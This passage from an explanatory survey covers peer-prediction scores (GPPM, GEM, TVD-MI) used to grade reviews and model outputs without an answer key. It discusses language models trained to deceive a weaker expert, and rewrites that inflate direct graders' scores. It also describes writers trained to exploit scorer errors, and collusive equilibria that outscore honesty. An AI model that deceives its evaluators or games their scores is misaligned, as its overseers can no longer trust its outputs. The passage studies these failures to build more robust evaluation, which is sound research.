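For models that don't provide such probabilities, a second version splits the peer's review into separate judgments. GPT-4 rates how strongly the first review contradicts or supports each judgment, from −3 to 3. The score is the sum of these ratings, which roughly estimates the difference between the two log probabilities.

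Lu and colleagues prove that if the predictor's error, measured by KL divergence, is at most ε, a reviewer can gain at most ε by misreporting when her peer is honest and careful. A careful review also outscores an uninformed one by at least the mutual information minus ε.

They tested GPPM on reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2020. Replacing a human review with one from GPT-3.5 lowered the score by 10.0 on average, and using one from GPT-4 lowered it by 2.9. When the predictor could see the paper's abstract, the drops were 9.2 for GPT-3.5 and 5.4 for GPT-4. Showing the abstract helps because repeating it then adds little to a review's score.

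Single scores were very noisy. The drop for GPT-4 had a standard deviation of about 20, which implies that the human review scored higher in only about 56% of pairs, or 64% with the abstract. That may be enough to reward reviewers over many papers, but it is a poor basis for judging a single review.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) evaluates text with a similar method called GEM, the generative estimator for mutual information. GEM takes the log probability of the peer's text given the candidate's text, subtracts the log probability of the peer's text alone, and averages the result over many items. Without the subtraction, a candidate would get a low score whenever its peer's text was long or unusual.

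GEM's scores for about 180 student reviews of project proposals had a rank correlation of 0.43 with an instructor's grades. The correlation rose to 0.48 when the predictor was given an abstract of the proposal, and fell to 0.30 without the step that standardizes writing style. GPT-4o reached 0.54 when prompted to grade the reviews directly.

GEM also scored reviews of 2023 ICLR papers by some large language models higher than those by human reviewers. When the predictor was given the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviews scored highest. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models had raised their scores by repeating these statements, which human reviewers often leave out.

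### Asking only whether two texts match

A predictor that gives exact probabilities to long texts is hard to get right. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a language model a simpler question: do these two texts come from the same source? Their measure, TVD-MI, uses total variation distance in place of the logarithm. It is half the sum, over all possible pairs of reports, of

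|p(both reports together) − p(first report) × p(second report)|

To estimate it, the developer shows the model some matched pairs and some mismatched ones, then calculates

share of matched pairs recognized + share of mismatched pairs recognized − 1

For the bridges, the best rule is to answer "same bridge" whenever two reports agree. Two inspectors of the same bridge agree 88% of the time, and inspectors of different bridges agree 68% of the time. The rule is therefore correct for 88% of matched pairs and 32% of mismatched pairs, which gives 0.88 + 0.32 − 1 = 0.20.

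The model only has to classify whether a pair is more common than chance would predict, not by how much. Two reports of a crack occur together 3.5 times as often as they would by chance, and two reports of no crack only 1.16 times as often, but both count as matches. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that a worse classifier can only underestimate TVD-MI.

The simpler question also has a statistical advantage. Robertson and Koyejo prove an upper limit on how much information any method can certify from a sample without assuming anything about how the texts are distributed. For ordinary mutual information, the limit is about 17 with 1,000 pairs, and using ten times as many pairs raises it by only 4.6. TVD-MI never exceeds 1, and with 1,000 pairs its limit is already almost 1.

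Robertson and Koyejo rewrote texts to mislead the evaluator, then checked how often it scored a pair of faithful texts above a pair with a problematic one. TVD-MI did so 70% to 77% of the time and direct grading 54% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Robertson and Koyejo warn that a writer may still gain by adding shared but unhelpful content.

### Comparing the scores

In the 2026 comparison mentioned in section 8, Xu and colleagues tested these scores on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They also introduced a version of TVD-MI that works on single statements. A language model splits the matching reference text and an unrelated one into statements, then judges whether the candidate supports each statement. The score compares the candidate's support for the two sets. Generic remarks add little to the score because they tend to support both sets.

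The tests included 37 comparisons in which a text lost information, so its score should have fallen. Another 30 used rewrites that changed a text's presentation or tone without adding information, so its score should not have risen. Four of the datasets also had human ratings.

| Score | Average rank correlation with human ratings | Lost information missed (of 37) | Empty rewrites rewarded (of 30) |
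|---|---|---|---|
| Four language models grading directly | 0.42 to 0.48 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |
| GEM | 0.30 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI on whole texts | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |
| TVD-MI on statements | 0.28 | 3 | 0 |

Direct grading matched people's ratings best but was easy to inflate. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave higher grades in 20 of the 30 rewriting tests when it graded texts directly, but the same rewrites did not inflate scores when it served as the reader inside TVD-MI, so the resistance comes from the question put to the model. Rewording raised GEM's scores on the ICLR reviews by only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.17 and 0.25 for the two most robust direct graders.

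TVD-MI on whole texts often failed to detect lost information. In two datasets it also failed to penalize reviews whose verdict had been reversed, which makes sense because a favorable and a hostile review can concern the same paper. The statement version had three misses, all involving fluent texts written from very little context, such as a question alone or the opening of an article. Direct graders often scored such texts higher than the originals.

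Only two of the seven datasets tested scoring against peers, because the other five used a reference text treated as correct. A result of zero means only that there was no statistically significant increase, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that random variation in their scores may hide some effects. The rewrites were fixed in advance, whereas training would reinforce whatever wording raises the score.

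#### The guarantee and its error term

Xu and colleagues give a guarantee for all scores of this kind. Suppose that, for every rewrite in some class, the average score is within ε of the true mutual information. Then

score of rewrite ≤ information in rewrite + ε ≤ information in original + ε ≤ score of original + 2ε

The middle step is the data-processing inequality. No rewrite in the class can therefore raise the average score by more than 2ε.

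This limit is useful only if ε is small. If ε is 0.1, a rewrite could gain up to 0.2, more than the 0.165 that honest bridge reports earn on average. The bound on the error must also hold for every manipulated text, including kinds that the language model has rarely seen, and Xu and colleagues note that ε may be large for these. A writer trained against the score would also learn to exploit such errors, as happens with a reward model (section 1).

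### Evaluating and training models with weak predictors

Peer prediction is most attractive when no trustworthy grader understands the answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models that may be trying to deceive a weaker model. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert though it may be very weak, predicts each participant's answer with and without seeing another participant's answer. An answer scores well if seeing it improves the expert's predictions of the other answers.

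Their training experiment used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, without the correct answers. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it with DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher peer prediction score as the preferred one. The scores came from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and a small expert model with 135 million parameters. The DPO training recovered most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than training on grades from the same small model or from one with 7 billion parameters.

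That result is encouraging, but three of the four copies were honest. It shows that a weak predictor can help a mostly honest group correct a dishonest model, which is easier than making a whole group honest.

In evaluation, a larger expert did not mean better scores. The table shows how closely the scores tracked whether individual answers were correct:

| Size of the expert or grader | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
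|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert has to rely on the answer it reads, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one misleads it. A strong expert can work out much of the answer itself. They also found that direct graders did worse than guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

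The correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong, but this doesn't explain the negative ones. With the largest expert, correct answers tended to get lower scores. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, so a developer would still need an answer key, though a much smaller one.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the correlation between average score and average accuracy varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect that models' background beliefs differ less in scientific subjects, and the theory requires these differences to be limited.

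#### Self-training on a group's answer

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use the information score without a separate expert. Three small models answer a mathematics problem in turn, and each sees the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the reference, and the order changes between rounds of training. For every other answer, its own model calculates

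score = log p(last answer, given its own answer) − log p(last answer)

Each model then trains on its own answer, with a weight that falls as the score rises. The weight is 0.27 for a score of 3 and 0.73 for a score of −3. The model that wrote the last answer trains on it at full weight.

After five rounds, average accuracy had risen by 3.0, 2.2 and 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems. Training used the test problems, though not their solutions, so the gains may not carry over to new problems. Feng and colleagues report that plain self-training and training on majority answers don't account for the improvement.

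It is unclear why the method works. The paper describes a large weight as a stronger correction for an answer that disagrees with the group. But the paper's loss, as printed, makes each model's own answer more likely, and does so most strongly when that answer disagrees. The convergence theorem doesn't explain why the method works either, because it assumes that the group's signal keeps improving as long as any model has some ability. Under that assumption every model would eventually become perfect, but the measured gains leveled off.

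### Honesty as one equilibrium among several

The proofs show that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else is honest, no single writer expects to gain by lying. Other equilibria can exist. Suppose all the inspectors agree to report a crack in every bridge, and the scorer keeps using the old percentages. Each inspector then scores 1.25 every time, while honest reporting averages 0.165. An inspector who breaks the agreement and reports no crack scores −0.98.

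A scorer who learned about the agreement would become certain of every report. Both log probabilities and the score would then be zero. Qiu and colleagues rely on this kind of adjustment to prove that no equilibrium scores higher than honesty. In their theorem, the experts receive a log score for their predictions, so they learn how participants actually write. Even then, honesty can tie with other equilibria. If all inspectors swapped the words "crack" and "no crack", a scorer who had learned the new code would still give them a score of 0.165.

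Their experiments used experts that did not learn. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, the scores favored honesty when one participant was deceptive and deception when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, the scores often still favored honesty against three deceivers, though not consistently. Peer prediction also worked in tests with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families, so it doesn't always just reward the majority. Qiu and colleagues leave a guarantee against collusion to future work.

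### Shared errors and shared tastes

Honesty is an equilibrium only if everyone, including the scorer, starts with the same beliefs about how reports relate to each other. Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle in their slides to show what can go wrong. When a circle of radius 1 rolls once around a circle of radius 3, most people say it turns three times, but the correct answer is four. The people who set this problem for the 1982 SAT, an American college admission test, also got it wrong.

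Suppose the scorer initially assigns equal probability to a peer saying three or four, and after reading a writer's answer, raises the probability that the peer gives the same answer to 80%. If 90% of peers actually say three, a writer's expected score is 0.33 for saying three and −0.78 for saying four. A writer who knows both the correct answer and the common mistake therefore expects a higher score for repeating the mistake.

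An ideal scorer would avoid this, because a person who understands the puzzle can also predict how others will get it wrong. A full explanation of why the answer is four could then help the scorer predict that most peers will say three. But the scorer has to make that inference instead of expecting peers to agree with the explanation.

Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for groups with different starting beliefs. It shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if the participants and experts are numerous and representative enough. The required number grows with the variety of possible answers. Even if we allow a gain from lying as large as the theorem's two measures of variation combined, a question with four options requires about 70 participants and 70 experts, and free text of up to a thousand characters requires about 80,000 of each. Their experiments used only a handful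 of models, so any evidence that the method works on free text has to come from the experimental measurements, not the theorem.

Adding participants doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, as language models trained on similar text often do. A peer's answer doesn't show whether agreement comes from knowledge or from a common source. Xu and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote all the peer reviews, GEM might unfairly give GPT-4o the highest score. They therefore want some reference texts to contain original human judgments.

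The opposite problem affects a writer who knows something nobody else does. If a reviewer finds an error that no other reviewer will notice, reporting it doesn't help predict their reviews, so her most valuable remark adds nothing to her score. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large, diverse group, so that no one can be sure of being the only person who knows something. They call this a heuristic and say they are not satisfied with it.

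For evaluative sentences, even independent and honest agreement is hard to interpret. Two readers may both write "This essay is well argued" because the argument is sound, or because both enjoy a confident style, and the mutual information is the same either way. Measuring common taste may suit a restaurant guide, since its readers probably share that taste. But if everyone in a group thinks that the younger person should always apologize first, "You should apologize" will predict their advice well whether or not the user owes an apology. As with a grader's verdict (section 6), the score then rewards accurately forecasting what certain people will say.
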